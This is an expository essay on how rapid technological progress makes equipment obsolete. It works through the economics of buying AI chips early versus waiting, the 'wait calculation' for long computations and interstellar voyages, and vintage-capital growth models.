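# Obsolescence and the returns to waiting under rapid technological change

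## Why early investment can lose when technology improves fast

Obsolescence is the loss of a machine's value because something better or cheaper has appeared, even though the machine still works. Owners can mostly ignore it when technology improves slowly, but when technology improves fast, it can cost them more than breakdowns and interest combined. An investor who buys early may then end up worse off than one who left the money in the bank and bought later. Economists have modeled the problem since the late 1950s, and AI has made it pressing again because AI chips improve much faster than most equipment.

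Two hypothetical firms each have $10 million. The first spends it today on 100 machines at $100,000 each. The second keeps its money in the bank for a year at 5% interest, and by then a machine's worth of capability costs only $50,000. With its $10.5 million, the second firm can buy the equivalent of 210 of the original machines, while the first still has 100.

If the early buyer's machines earned nothing during the year, the late buyer is ahead by more than two to one. But if they earned money, the early buyer can spend it on more machines at the same new price the late buyer pays. It needs 110 more units to catch up, which cost $5.5 million. The early buyer is therefore ahead only if its machines earned more than $5.5 million that year after running costs.

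### What the machines earned

The machines in this example are capital, which *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, defines as everything productive besides labour, including the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. A machine's net rent is what it earns in a year after running costs, whether the owner uses it or lets it out, but before subtracting the fall in the machine's own value. The yield (y) is net rent divided by the machine's current price, so the early buyer needed a yield of 55%. Whoever buys a machine gives up interest, which is what the money would have earned if lent out.

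The early buyer's chances also depend on reinvestment, or using income to buy more productive assets instead of consuming it. If the owners had paid themselves the $5.5 million and spent it, the firm would own only its 100 old machines.

A yield of 55% would be extraordinary for a factory or an office block, but it has recently been modest for AI equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at $4.5 million, including its share of land, building and cooling. In October 2025, cloud companies' list prices for renting such a rack were $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, while running it cost about $0.19 million a year. At those figures, a rack would pay for itself in five to eight months. Because racks sometimes stand idle, large customers get discounts and cloud companies have overheads, the paper estimates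 about a year, with a wide margin for error.

A payback of one year is a yield of 100%. At that rate, the early buyer would have collected $10 million, bought 200 new units with it, and held 300 units, compared with the late buyer's 210. So at late-2025 rents, an early buyer could have come out ahead even if the technology had improved twofold within twelve months. But those rents were charged during a shortage, when data centres were running close to full capacity, and a buyer could not be sure they would last.

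### Decay and obsolescence

Machines also lose capacity each year through wear and failure, which is called physical decay (d). AI chips are prone to it because they run hot, and heat may raise their failure rate. If a tenth of the early buyer's machines fail during the year, 90 are left, and the buyer must purchase 120 more to catch up, at a cost of $6 million. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statisticians who value machines and buildings, calculates the cost of using an asset for a year as its purchase price plus a year's interest, minus its resale value at the end of the year. Here that is $10.5 million minus $4.5 million, which is also $6 million. Decay accounts for $0.5 million of this, interest for $0.5 million, and obsolescence for $5 million.

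Obsolescence lowers a machine's value without changing the machine itself. In the OECD's example, the value of existing electromechanical calculators fell suddenly and sharply when electronic ones arrived in the 1960s, even though the old machines still added and multiplied as well as before.

AI chips may be following the same pattern. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that once the company's new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation. Figures from the same talk, reported in Lockwood (2025), *GTC 2025 recap*, suggest why. A megawatt of electricity produces about 2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models write) per second on Hopper chips and 9.2 million on Blackwell racks. Where electricity is scarce, an old chip takes up power that a new one would use better, so it can lose more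 value than its lower speed alone would explain. The opening example, in which an old machine keeps half its price, understates this loss. However, Huang has a commercial interest in promoting Blackwell, and the cloud company CoreWeave has signed rental contracts running into 2029 for A100 chips, which date from 2020 and are older than Hopper, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

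### Progress that needs new machines, and progress that does not

So far the doubling has come from better machines, which is called embodied progress. The economist Robert Solow, who modeled it in 1958, gave the standard illustration. In *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, Solow (2001) recalled that clever jet engines could not raise productivity until airlines bought jets. An airline with propeller planes was stuck with the technology of their vintage, the date they were built.

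Disembodied progress improves old machines too. For example, a faster algorithm can speed up a chip that is already installed. Hercowitz, in *The "Embodiment" Controversy*, distinguishes embodied from disembodied progress by whether it requires investment before it can raise output. Some cases fall in between. Solow had heard that much chemical engineering technology is designed so that firms can fit it to existing plants cheaply.

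Buying early penalises a firm only when the progress is embodied in new machines. Suppose instead that the whole doubling comes from a program that runs equally well on old machines, and that a machine still costs $100,000. The late buyer's $10.5 million now buys 105 machines. Ignoring breakdowns, the early buyer has 100, each twice as capable as when it was new, and needs $500,000 of net rent to catch up, rather than $5.5 million. That $500,000 is the interest the late buyer earned by waiting.

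The frontier is the best technology that anyone can buy or build at a given date. The rate of frontier improvement (g) is the yearly rate, continuously compounded, at which a given sum buys more capability. Machines getting better at the same price and machines getting cheaper at the same quality count equally toward g, and both are happening fast in AI. Solow pointed out that the two are indistinguishable in aggregate statistics.

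For AI chips, the research group Epoch AI (2026) finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year on average since 2023. That makes g about 0.40, with a doubling every 1.7 years. The e-folding time, in which a steadily growing quantity multiplies by about 2.72, is 1/g, or two and a half years. The opening example, with its doubling in a single year, therefore assumes faster improvement than the average. But the improvement was uneven. Epoch AI found almost no gain through mid-2024, and then a rough doubling as Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. A firm that bought just before that jump was in a similar position to the early buyer in the example.

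AI as a whole has improved much faster than chips have. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, has been falling around five- to tenfold a year. Better chips can explain at most a small part of that fall. Thinner profit margins may explain some of the rest, but much of it presumably comes from better models and software. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also lists software and algorithms as a large source of speedups separate from hardware. Owners of old chips benefit from these improvements to the extent that the new models and software run on those chips.

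### How small differences in growth decide who owns what

One year's win or loss matters less than whether it recurs. If one investor's wealth grows at a continuously compounded rate a and another's at rate b, the ratio R of the first fortune to the second after t years is

R(t) = R(0) · e^((a − b)t)

If two investors start with equal wealth and one's wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster, the ratio between their fortunes after 50 years is e^2.5, or about 12 to 1. The faster-growing investor then holds 92% of their combined wealth. The ratio depends only on the gap between the growth rates, so rates of 7% and 2% produce the same ratio as 60% and 55%. Selection is the process by which investors whose wealth grows faster come to hold a rising share of all wealth, as happens here.

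A 5-point gap between two investors' growth rates can come from better investments or from thrift. If both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests 90% of the return and the other 40%, their fortunes grow at 9% and 4%. A single loss does far less harm than a persistently lower growth rate. An investor who loses half a fortune on machines that become obsolete, but otherwise grows 5 points faster than a rival, makes up the loss in about 14 years. If the same loss recurs with every generation of machines, it lowers the investor's growth rate, and more time does not make up for it.

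Under the market selection hypothesis, a stronger claim along these lines, the people who maximise the growth of their wealth end up dominating asset markets. The hypothesis holds more easily in a closed group than in a real economy. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), the arrival of new people is enough to make it fail. Today many of the largest new fortunes come from founders who started with little. Trammell expects this to stop once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because those systems will be capital that somebody owns. Whether it stops altogether depends partly on later entrants, the firms and investors who build after others have and can use newer technology.

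### What a takeoff changes

A takeoff is a period in which AI makes technology and output grow far faster than before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one argument for expecting a takeoff. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI systems can do about as much research as humans, total research effort grows at closer to the AI rate. The paper estimates that this would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

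A takeoff would raise the return on capital. Machines currently need people to work them, so each additional machine earns less than the one before. In Trammell's example, a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. If AI and robots can do the workers' part, additional capital keeps earning, and better technology raises what it earns. Trammell thinks interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times 5%. Savers would also push rates up, because people who expect to be much richer soon want a high return before they will put off spending. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes this among its reasons for watching interest rates.

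A takeoff that fit a century of progress into ten years would also make capital goods obsolete much faster. Solow cites an estimate that the technology in new capital goods improved by close to 4% a year in the decades after the Second World War. Ten times that pace would be about 40% a year, roughly the rate at which AI chips have improved since 2023. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that trucks, turbines and machine tools would start to lose value the way AI chips do now. Early buyers' net rent and losses would both rise, and knowing that a takeoff is happening isn't enough to tell which would rise more.

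As of June 2026, the Stanford group saw no decisive sign in US economic data that a takeoff had begun. It rated seven of its twelve indicators as neutral, three as mild evidence of a takeoff and two as strong evidence. One of those two, capital's share of income, had been rising for years.

### Three answers to the early buyer's question

The plainest argument for waiting is in a half-joking 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, and showed that any calculation needing more than about 26 months on current machines would finish sooner if it were started later on better ones. This is a wait calculation, which means working out when to start in order to finish a task soonest, or achieve the most by a deadline, while technology keeps improving. The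 machines in this example earn nothing while they run, so someone who starts early has no income with which to catch up.

The opposing view is that investing early is better because earnings compound. If a machine pays for itself within a year or two, its owner can buy the next vintage out of income and still keep the old one. Trammell advises anyone who wants a large share of future wealth to "start accumulating capital as early as possible". But someone who saves money to buy a later machine is also accumulating capital, so this advice is more against consumption than against waiting.

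Others hold that competition sets prices so that neither buyer comes out ahead on average. According to the OECD manual, buyers bid up the price of an asset when they expect an unusually high return, and stay away from assets with too low an expected return until their prices fall. In the opening example, allowing for breakdowns, prices and rents would adjust until the first year's net rent was about 60% of the purchase price, and the two firms would do equally well. But prices can reflect only the obsolescence that buyers foresee, and the OECD's example of unforeseen obsolescence is the electronic calculator.

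## The wait calculation: when starting later means finishing sooner

The case for waiting is strongest when a job produces nothing useful until it ends. A long computation gives no answer before its last step, and a probe on its way to another star sends back no pictures of that star's planets. If only the finishing date matters, the best starting date depends on how long the job would take today and how fast the technology is improving.

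### Deriving the best starting date

Suppose a job would take N years with the best equipment that a fixed budget buys today. The frontier improves at rate g, so after s years the same money buys e^(gs) times as much capability, and the job takes only N·e^(−gs) years. Someone who waits s years before starting therefore finishes after

T(s) = s + N·e^(−gs)

years. Take a job of 30 years and a g of 10% a year. Starting today means finishing in year 30. After a wait of one year the job takes 27.1 years and ends in year 28.1, so a year of idleness brings the finish almost two years closer. After a wait of 20 years the job takes only four years and ends in year 24. That still beats starting today, but it is not the best anyone can do.

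Another year of waiting always costs a year. What it saves is roughly g times the length the job has at that date, because the equipment gets faster by about that fraction. Waiting pays while the saving is larger than the cost, and the best moment to start comes when the two are equal:

g·N·e^(−gs) = 1, which gives s* = (1/g)·ln(gN)

In the example, s* is 10·ln 3, or about 11 years. The job then takes 10 years and ends in year 21, nine years sooner than if it had begun immediately.

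Those 10 years are the e-folding time, 1/g. Substituting s* into N·e^(−gs) gives 1/g for any N, so a bigger job lengthens the wait, but work begun on the best starting date always takes one e-folding time, whether it would have taken 30 years at the outset or 30,000. If N is already below 1/g, the logarithm is negative and the best starting date is in the past, so starting now is best.

The best wait grows only with the logarithm of N, so the gain is small for jobs slightly over the threshold and large for very long ones. Waiting the best amount of time saves 15% on a job of twice the e-folding time, 67% on one of ten times, and over 99% on one of a thousand times.

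Starting slightly before or after the best date delays the finish only slightly. In the 30-year example, starting five years too late delays the finish by about a year, and starting five years too early delays it by about a year and a half.

The same threshold appears when the deadline is fixed and the amount of work can vary. If the deadline is D years away, starting after s years gets e^(gs)·(D − s) units of work done, which is largest when D − s = 1/g. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies this version to training AI models.

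### The astronomers' computer

Gottbrath and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, considered a computer bought with a fixed grant. If the computing power that the grant can buy doubles every 18 months, waiting saves time only when the calculation would take more than 26 months on today's machine. This threshold is the e-folding time of the technology, 18/ln 2. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on today's machine finishes soonest if it starts after a year. It then runs for 26 months and ends after 38, about three and a quarter months earlier than if it had started immediately.

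That is a gain of 8%, which a delayed delivery or a bug in the code could easily erase. The argument is stronger for longer jobs. By the same formula, a 100-month calculation finishes soonest if it starts after 35 months, for a total of 61 months including the wait.

The astronomers also worked out how long someone can wait without finishing later. A 40-month calculation finishes at about the same time whether it begins today or after 25 months. They pointed out that if a calculation takes less than 26 months, nobody who starts it later with the same budget can finish sooner.

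The threshold depends on how fast the technology improves. At the 49% yearly improvement in AI chips since 2023, it would be 30 months. Epoch AI has also used a slower rate for AI hardware, 35% a year, to estimate how long training runs should last. At that rate the threshold would be 40 months, and a three-year job that was worth postponing in 1999 would be worth starting at once.

### A voyage to Barnard's Star

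In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds it already settled by people who left Earth later in faster ships. The prospect of being overtaken could discourage anyone from leaving. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap and calculated when to leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away.

The example starts with a ship that can travel at 150 kilometres per second and would take 12,000 years to complete the voyage. That is roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto's orbit, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight. Kennedy assumed that growth would continue at about 1.4% a year and ship speeds would double every 100 years.

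The assumptions of 1.4% annual growth and a speed that doubles every 100 years are consistent if the 1.4% is the growth of a civilisation's power supply. Power then doubles in 50 years, but a ship's speed grows at only half the rate of power. A ship of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², so doubling its speed takes four times the energy. If a civilisation always gives the same share of its power to a launch, and the ship's mass stays the same, speed rises with the square root of power. Power growing at a continuous rate p therefore gives speed growing at p/2. Growth of 1.4% a year is a continuous rate of 1.39%, so g for speed is 0.695% a year, which gives a doubling time of about 100 years and an e-folding time of 144 years.

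The formula above now gives the best wait. The voyage today would take 83 times the e-folding time, and the natural logarithm of 83 is 4.42. Multiplying by 144 years gives a wait of about 636 years, followed by a voyage of 144 years at about 4% of the speed of light. The travellers would arrive about 780 years from now, instead of 12,000. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) reproduces a passage in which Kennedy gives the wait as 635 years and the voyage as 145.

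A lower starting speed lengthens the best wait much less than one might expect. At 15 kilometres per second, about the speed of New Horizons, a voyage that left today would take 120,000 years, and the best wait would be 967 years. A tenfold reduction in starting speed adds 331 years to the wait but doesn't change how long the voyage takes after it.

Some sources cite other totals for the 2006 paper, in some cases because of misunderstandings. One is 790 years, a 690-year wait plus a 100-year voyage. Kennedy used those numbers to illustrate how much waiting can save, but the total is about ten years longer than the optimum. Some later accounts also treat the 1.4% as the growth rate of speed itself, which would make the best voyage 72 years long, half of what Kennedy reported.

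### Why nobody should wait forever

Millis (2010), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, credited Kennedy and others with showing that a probe leaving late enough will not be overtaken. Millis gave the name "incessant obsolescence postulate" to the opposing idea that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will get there sooner and with more modern equipment. If that were always true, no ship should ever leave.

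On a voyage to Barnard's Star, waiting to leave brings an earlier arrival only up to a certain date. A ship that leaves on that date arrives in year 780. One that leaves a century earlier is half as fast and arrives in year 825. One that leaves a century later is twice as fast and needs only 72 years for the trip, but it arrives in year 808. Waiting yet another century could save at most 72 years of travel, so the ship would arrive even later.

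The travellers who leave at the best date will still have an obsolete ship when they arrive. After a voyage of one e-folding time, the ships then leaving Earth will be 2.72 times as fast as theirs, but none of those ships will arrive first. A machine can therefore become obsolete during a job even if its owner did not start too early.

Many readers of Centauri Dreams responded to the first paper by arguing about whether to wait at all. Kennedy replied that almost everyone had missed the point that any systematic growth makes it possible to calculate which departure date gives the earliest arrival. That date matters most to groups racing to settle the same planet: "Leave at the wrong time and you'll end up last in the race." The abstract of the 2006 paper calls it irrational to hold back for fear that future technology will make the journey redundant. *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy, 2013)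 adds that would-be settlers should treat the choice of date as a significant risk of the voyage.

### Speed records and the speed of light

*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) found a much shorter wait by assuming faster progress. Heller calculated the growth in speed from an 1804 steam locomotive, which moved at about 1 metre per second, to the Voyager 1 probe, which was leaving the solar system at 17,000 metres per second in 2015. Speed grew by 4.72% a year over that period, which means it doubled every 15 years and had an e-folding time of 21.7 years. At that rate, waiting gains nothing once the trip would take about 20 years or less. If a voyage would take 100 years today, waiting 33 years before leaving gives the earliest arrival, 55 years from now.

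The best departure date depends heavily on the growth rate. With Heller's growth rate and a starting speed of 150 kilometres per second, the best time to leave for Barnard's Star is less than 140 years away, compared with 635 years in Kennedy's calculation.

| Source | Length of the job if begun today | Time for the technology to double | Best wait | Length of the job after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
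| Gottbrath and colleagues | 41.2 months | 18 months | 12 months | 26 months |
| Kennedy, 2006 | 12,000 years | 100 years (speed) | 635 years | 145 years |
| Heller | 100 years | 15 years (speed) | 33 years | 22 years |

Speed cannot go on doubling, however, because nothing travels faster than light. Heller therefore assumed that the ship's kinetic energy grows steadily and calculated the speed from that energy. Far below the speed of light, four times the energy gives twice the speed, as before. Close to the speed of light, extra energy adds hardly any speed, and the travel time can never be shorter than light's.

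The speed of light limits how much time waiting can save. A ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light would take 111 years to reach a star 100 light years away. No future ship could make the trip in less than 100 years, so one that left more than 11 years later could not arrive first. By the simple formula, waiting would still be better, since 111 years is far longer than Heller's e-folding time of 21.7 years. The formula fails here because it assumes that travel times can keep shrinking towards zero.

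For near stars the correction is small. In the 100-year example, the best wait for a trip to Alpha Centauri falls from 33.1 to 32.8 years. The ship should leave once it can travel at 19.6% of the speed of light, whenever that may be, and it will arrive in about 22 years. For 70 Ophiuchi, at 16.6 light years, the best departure speed is 57% of the speed of light. That voyage takes 29 years, noticeably more than one e-folding time, because going faster has become too hard to be worth the wait. The reason to wait should also weaken for other technologies as they approach a physical limit.

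### What the calculation assumes

Gottbrath and colleagues assumed a fixed budget, spent once. If the money earns interest before it is spent, and the work can be divided among several machines, the computing power it buys grows at g plus the interest rate. Waiting then becomes worthwhile for slightly shorter jobs. At 5% interest, their threshold falls from 26 months to about 23 and a half. A larger initial budget favors starting earlier. Doubling it halves N, which brings the best starting date forward by one doubling time, or 18 months. A well-funded laboratory can therefore be right to start a job today even if a laboratory with less money should delay the same job.

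The wait calculation assumes no upgrades along the way. This suits a starship, which cannot easily change engines between stars, but a computation can often move to a new machine. If the astronomers start their 41.2-month job today, and a second grant of the same size lets them buy a new computer after a year and continue the job on it, they finish after about 30 months, compared with 38 for the best wait on a single grant. This costs twice as much, so it does not refute the calculation, but someone who expects more money later has less reason to leave today's money unspent. Disembodied progress, such as a better program, also weakens the case for waiting because it can speed up a job that is already running.

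The calculation assumes that progress is steady and foreseeable. If computers stopped improving on the day the astronomers decided to wait a year, they would finish 12 months later than if they had started at once, not three months sooner as they had hoped. Kennedy accepted that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change, but thought that growth was resilient and that a sudden leap big enough to justify extra waiting was unlikely.

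The record of spacecraft speeds gives weaker support for assuming continued growth. Heller's trend line dates Voyager 1's speed to 2015, though the probe left Earth in 1977. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected to this and added that the speeds at which probes leave Earth have hardly risen since the 1960s. The objection is sound. If Voyager 1's speed is dated to 1977, the same two points give growth of almost 6% a year up to then, and speeds have barely increased since.

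Speeds can also jump ahead of the trend. Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push gram-sized sails with lasers, aimed to reach 20% of the speed of light by about 2040. Ships would not reach that speed until 2191 on Heller's trend line, so anyone who relied on the trend and waited would be about 150 years late if Starshot succeeded.

Even smooth growth is hard to forecast accurately enough to choose a departure date. Millis found that world energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007, and used rates one standard deviation below and above that average, 0.16% and 3.62%, as the bounds for his forecasts. With a starting speed of 150 kilometres per second, the best time to leave for Barnard's Star is about 2,800 years away at the lower rate and about 300 years away at the higher. This range overstates the uncertainty, since a long-run average varies less than single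 years do, but a much narrower range would still leave the date uncertain by more than a century.

The wait calculation assumes that technology will improve whether or not the people waiting start work. A few astronomers can put off buying a computer without slowing the chip industry, but if every customer did the same, chipmakers would lose the sales that pay for better chips. A Centauri Dreams reader recalled a computation that took a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and would later have run in under two hours on a $400 home computer. The reader pointed out that waiting works only for people who are not creating the hardware.

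The argument for waiting is harder to apply to starships than to computers, because starships have no other customers to keep development going while one buyer waits. If nobody builds slow starships, it is unclear who would learn to build fast ones. Kennedy's growth rate is for the whole economy, which would keep producing more power even if nobody left for the stars, but more power would not by itself produce an engine. Millis concluded that launching soon and often makes more sense if the aim is to stimulate technology.

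The formula s + N·e^(−gs) counts only the time until the job is finished, so it gives no value to anything the equipment produces before then. This is reasonable for a probe that reports only on arrival, but not for a computer that its owner could rent out or a calculation whose early results are worth publishing, because waiting then means losing rental income or delaying those results.

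## Vintage-capital models: how new machines take the earnings of old ones

Unlike the crew of a starship, the owner of a machine earns income while it is in use. Whether that income justifies buying early depends partly on how quickly it shrinks as better machines arrive. Economists study this decline with vintage-capital models, which track when each machine was built.

### Why economists began to track machines by date

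In 1957 Solow proposed what became the standard way to measure technological progress. An economist takes the growth of output, subtracts what the growth of labour and capital can explain, and counts the remainder as progress. The calculation treats all capital as alike, so it assumes that a machine from 1930 benefits from every later improvement as much as a new one does.

In 1960 Solow objected that the 1957 method treats all progress as "something like time-and-motion study", in which a firm rearranges the work and leaves the equipment alone (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic, *Accounting for Growth*, 2001). He thought that many innovations, if not most, are embodied in new equipment, and he later wrote that the 1957 method might have "grossly understated" the importance of investment. His 1960 model assumed the opposite extreme, that all progress is embodied.

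### Solow's model: adding old and new machines together

Solow's 1960 model assumes that firms can move workers freely among machines of every age. A machine with twice the capability of another then counts as two of it, and all machines add up to a single stock:

K(t) = sum over past years v of I(v) · q(v) · e^(−d(t − v))

Here I(v) is the money spent on machines in year v, and q(v) is the capability a dollar bought that year, which grows at rate g. The last factor is the fraction of capacity that remains after physical decay.

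Greenwood and Jovanovic use a d of 12.4% and a g of 4% for American equipment. At those rates, a machine bought ten years ago for $100,000 has 29% of its original capacity. A dollar now buys 1.49 times as much capacity as it did then, so new equipment that matches the old machine's remaining capacity costs about $19,400, and nobody would pay more than that for the old machine. In general, a machine loses value at the rate d + g, so at age a it is worth e^(−(d + g)a) of its purchase price.

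The machine's earnings fall at the same rate. Each year firms install better machines, but the workforce does not grow to match, so there are fewer workers for each unit of capability and each unit earns less. Workers also move to newer machines. In the example, the ten-year-old machine employs about a fifth as many people as a new one that cost the same. But its crew never falls to zero, so the owner never has a reason to scrap it.

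Buildings lose earnings in this way too, though slowly. The Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999) reports that rents in a sample of 200 American office buildings between 1988 and 1996 were about 1.5% lower for each year of a building's age. Some of that is presumably due to wear, and the article estimates technological progress in buildings at 1% a year.

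Greenwood and Jovanovic show that adding machines together like this works only with constant returns to scale, plants that are equally productive apart from their capital, and plants that never close. It fails if every plant needs a minimum number of workers, as real machines often do. A locomotive, for example, needs a driver however old it is.

### Machines with a fixed design

Leif Johansen in 1959 and W. E. G. Salter in 1960 analysed firms that cannot change a machine's design after building it. Johansen let firms choose among designs beforehand. Economists called this "putty-clay" because capital is soft until it is built and hard afterwards. *Neoclassical Growth with Fixed Factor Proportions* (Solow, Tobin and colleagues, 1971; first published in 1966) removed even that choice, so each machine has a fixed capacity and needs a fixed amount of labour.

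New machines reduce the earnings of old ones by raising wages. A new machine gets more output from each worker, so its owner can afford to pay more, and other firms must match that pay to keep their workers. An old machine still produces as much as it did when new, but its wage bill rises every year. Eventually wages absorb all of its revenue, its net rent falls to zero, and the owner scraps it.

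The purchase price does not affect this decision, because the owner cannot get it back. A new machine must earn enough to repay its price, while an old one only has to cover its running costs, so the two can operate side by side for years. The first diesel locomotive in the United States dates from 1925, according to Greenwood and Jovanovic, but diesels did not make up half of the locomotives in use until 1951 or 1952. Factories were also slow to adopt electricity in the early 1900s, partly because their water and steam equipment was so durable. Fast-growing industries, such as tobacco, switched first because they had to buy equipment anyway.

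Salter's research also gives a reason to prefer this model to Solow's. The best plant in the American blast furnace industry was twice as productive as the average, according to the Cleveland Fed article, and later studies found large gaps in other industries. In Solow's 1960 model there should be no such gap, because workers move until output per worker is the same on machines of every age. With fixed designs, a gap is unavoidable, although differences in management could also account for part of what Salter found.

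### When the owner scraps the machine

Suppose a machine produces output worth $100,000 a year and never wears out. Its running costs start at $40,000 a year and rise at rate g, because owners of newer machines keep bidding up the price of labour or energy. After a years its net rent is

100,000 − 40,000·e^(ga)

This reaches zero when e^(ga) = 2.5, so the owner scraps the machine at age

T = ln(2.5)/g = 0.916/g

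At a g of 5% that is 18.3 years, and at 20% it is 4.6 years.

| Age in years | Yearly net rent, g = 5% | Yearly net rent, g = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 | $57,900 | $51,100 |
| 2 | $55,800 | $40,300 |
| 4 | $51,100 | $11,000 |
| 5 | $48,600 | none (scrapped at 4.6) |
| 10 | $34,100 | none |
| 18 | $1,600 | none |

The most that a buyer should pay is the value of these net rents on the day of purchase, discounted at the interest rate r. Adding them up to the scrapping date gives

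V = 100,000·(1 − e^(−rT))/r − 40,000·(e^((g − r)T) − 1)/(g − r)

The first term is the discounted value of the output and the second is the discounted running costs. If the interest rate and g are both 5%, running costs grow exactly as fast as discounting shrinks them, so each year's running costs have a present value of $40,000 and the second term is 40,000·T. The output is worth $1,200,000 and the running costs $733,000, so the machine must cost less than the difference of $467,000, or about 4.7 years of its gross output.

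When g is 20%, the output is worth $409,500 and the running costs are $263,500, which leaves $146,000, or about 1.5 years of gross output. The machine is identical on its first day in both cases, but faster progress elsewhere cuts its value by more than two-thirds. A buyer who pays $146,000 needs an initial yield of 41% to earn 5% overall. At the slower rate, the corresponding yield is 13%.

For AI chips, it may be more natural to assume that running costs stay the same and the price of the output falls. If the price falls at rate g, the scrapping date is unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio of running costs to revenue. But the owner earns less before that date, so the most a buyer should pay drops to 3.6 years of initial output when g is 5%, and to 1.1 years when g is 20%.

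The starting level of running costs also matters. The rack of 72 Nvidia chips described earlier cost about $0.19 million a year to run, or 2% to 3% of its list rent in October 2025. If rents for a given amount of computing fell at 40% a year from then on, they would take nine or ten years to reach the rack's running costs. This helps explain why old chips can stay in service long after much better ones appear, although a failure could end a chip's life sooner.

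Workers can also get better at using an old machine. Greenwood and Jovanovic describe a cotton mill, Lawrence no. 2, that added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856 but raised its output per hour by 2.3% a year. If the machine in the example improved at that rate while running costs rose 5% a year, its life would lengthen from 18 years to 34. Few plants seem to improve that fast. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study of 2,000 firms, which found that learning raised a plant's productivity by 15% over its first fourteen years, or about 1% a year.

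Some of the earnings that old machines lose go to workers through higher wages or to customers through lower prices, rather than to the owners of new machines.

### How a scarce site can force out a working machine

So far the old machine has stayed in use until its net rent reached zero. It may have to be retired earlier if it occupies something that a new machine needs and that nobody can quickly make more of, such as a building plot or a grid connection.

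Suppose a data centre has a 10-megawatt connection that the utility refuses to enlarge, and its electricity is free. Its old chips earn $10 million a year. New chips drawing the same power would earn $46 million, in line with the 4.6-fold gain in output per megawatt from Nvidia's Hopper generation to Blackwell. Interest, wear and loss of value on the new chips come to $30 million a year, leaving $16 million. The owner gains $6 million a year by replacing chips that still earn $10 million.

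Both sets of chips would run if a second connection were free. Because it isn't, a competitor with new chips would pay up to $16 million a year to use the existing one, and an owner who keeps the old chips in place gives up that sum. If the owner counts it as a running cost, the old chips lose $6 million a year, so the ordinary scrapping rule still applies.

The result depends on the price of tokens. If that price falls by more than a sixth while the new chips' yearly cost stays at $30 million, the old chips should stay. Chips removed from one building may still be worth running in another with spare power. A scarce power connection therefore determines when a machine must leave the site, which may be well before anyone scraps it.

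### Why more saving does not mean permanently faster growth

Phelps (1962), in *The New View of Investment*, showed that saving and investing more does not permanently raise a country's growth rate, even if new technology arrives only in new machines. When a country first raises its saving rate, firms buy more new machines, so the average age of its equipment falls and output grows faster. But the extra machines grow old too. After some decades, the country has more machines of every vintage but the same mix of ages as before, and growth has returned to its former rate.

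In Solow's model with only embodied progress and a constant workforce, long-run growth is

α·g/(1 − α)

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The saving rate does not appear. With an α of 0.3 and a g of 4%, output grows at 1.7% a year whether the country saves a lot or a little. Saving does affect the level of output. If the country raises its saving rate by half, its output ends up about 19% higher than it would have been, but grows no faster from then on.

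When machines have fixed designs, extra saving also shortens their lives. Owners compete for the same workers to run more new machines, so wages take a larger share of output from the start. If running costs in the example began at 50% of output instead of 40%, with g at 5%, owners would scrap the machine after about 14 years instead of 18.

Some economists concluded that embodiment hardly mattered for policy. Edward Denison calculated in the 1960s that making the average machine a year newer would add little to output. With later figures, if machines improve by 4% a year and equipment's share of income is 17%, the gain is about 0.7%. Greenwood and Jovanovic reply that embodiment does matter for policy, because the source of progress determines which policies can speed it up. If machine makers learn by making machines, and other firms can copy what they learn, subsidising machine production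 can make a country better off.

Phelps's result concerns the saving of a whole economy. A single investor who reinvests more than others hardly affects wages or machine prices, so can still gain a growing share of wealth. The result also depends on labour remaining scarce. The growth rate given by the formula rises with α, from 6% a year at an α of 0.6 to 36% at 0.9. If machines could do all the work, α would be 1 and the formula would no longer give an answer. Extra machines would then keep their earnings, as in Trammell's account of full automation, and a higher saving rate would raise growth for as long as it lasted.

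### How much growth came through better equipment

Vintage models went out of fashion in the late 1960s. *Vintage Capital Growth Theory* (Boucekkine, de la Croix and Licandro, 2011) attributes this to their mathematical difficulty and to the controversy over embodiment. Solow recalled that everyone thought the idea was plausible but almost nobody could find evidence for it in the data. This was partly because embodiment affects measured growth through changes in the average age of equipment, which barely changes when investment is steady.

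In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) instead measured g for equipment by the fall in its price relative to consumer goods. If equipment makers learn to produce 3% more from the same resources, competition should lower that relative price by about 3%.

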